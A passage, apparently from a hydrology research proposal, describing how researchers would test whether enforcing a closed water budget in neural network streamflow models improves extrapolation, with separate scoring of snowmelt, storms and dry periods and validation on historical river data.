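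The researchers would report budget violations, errors in flow and errors in the predicted change separately for each catchment. They should also score snowmelt, storms and dry periods separately, as Li and colleagues do in HydroTuring, so that opposite errors don't cancel. If closing the budget alone reduced the error in the predicted change, that would be direct evidence that conservation helps networks extrapolate. If the error fell only after the researchers added the PET limit or the process equations, the improvement would be due to those additions, possibly in combination with the closed budget. The researchers could then train the same versions on river data from 1960–1990 and test them on data from 2000–2023, to check whether the ranking from the simulations holds for real catchments.
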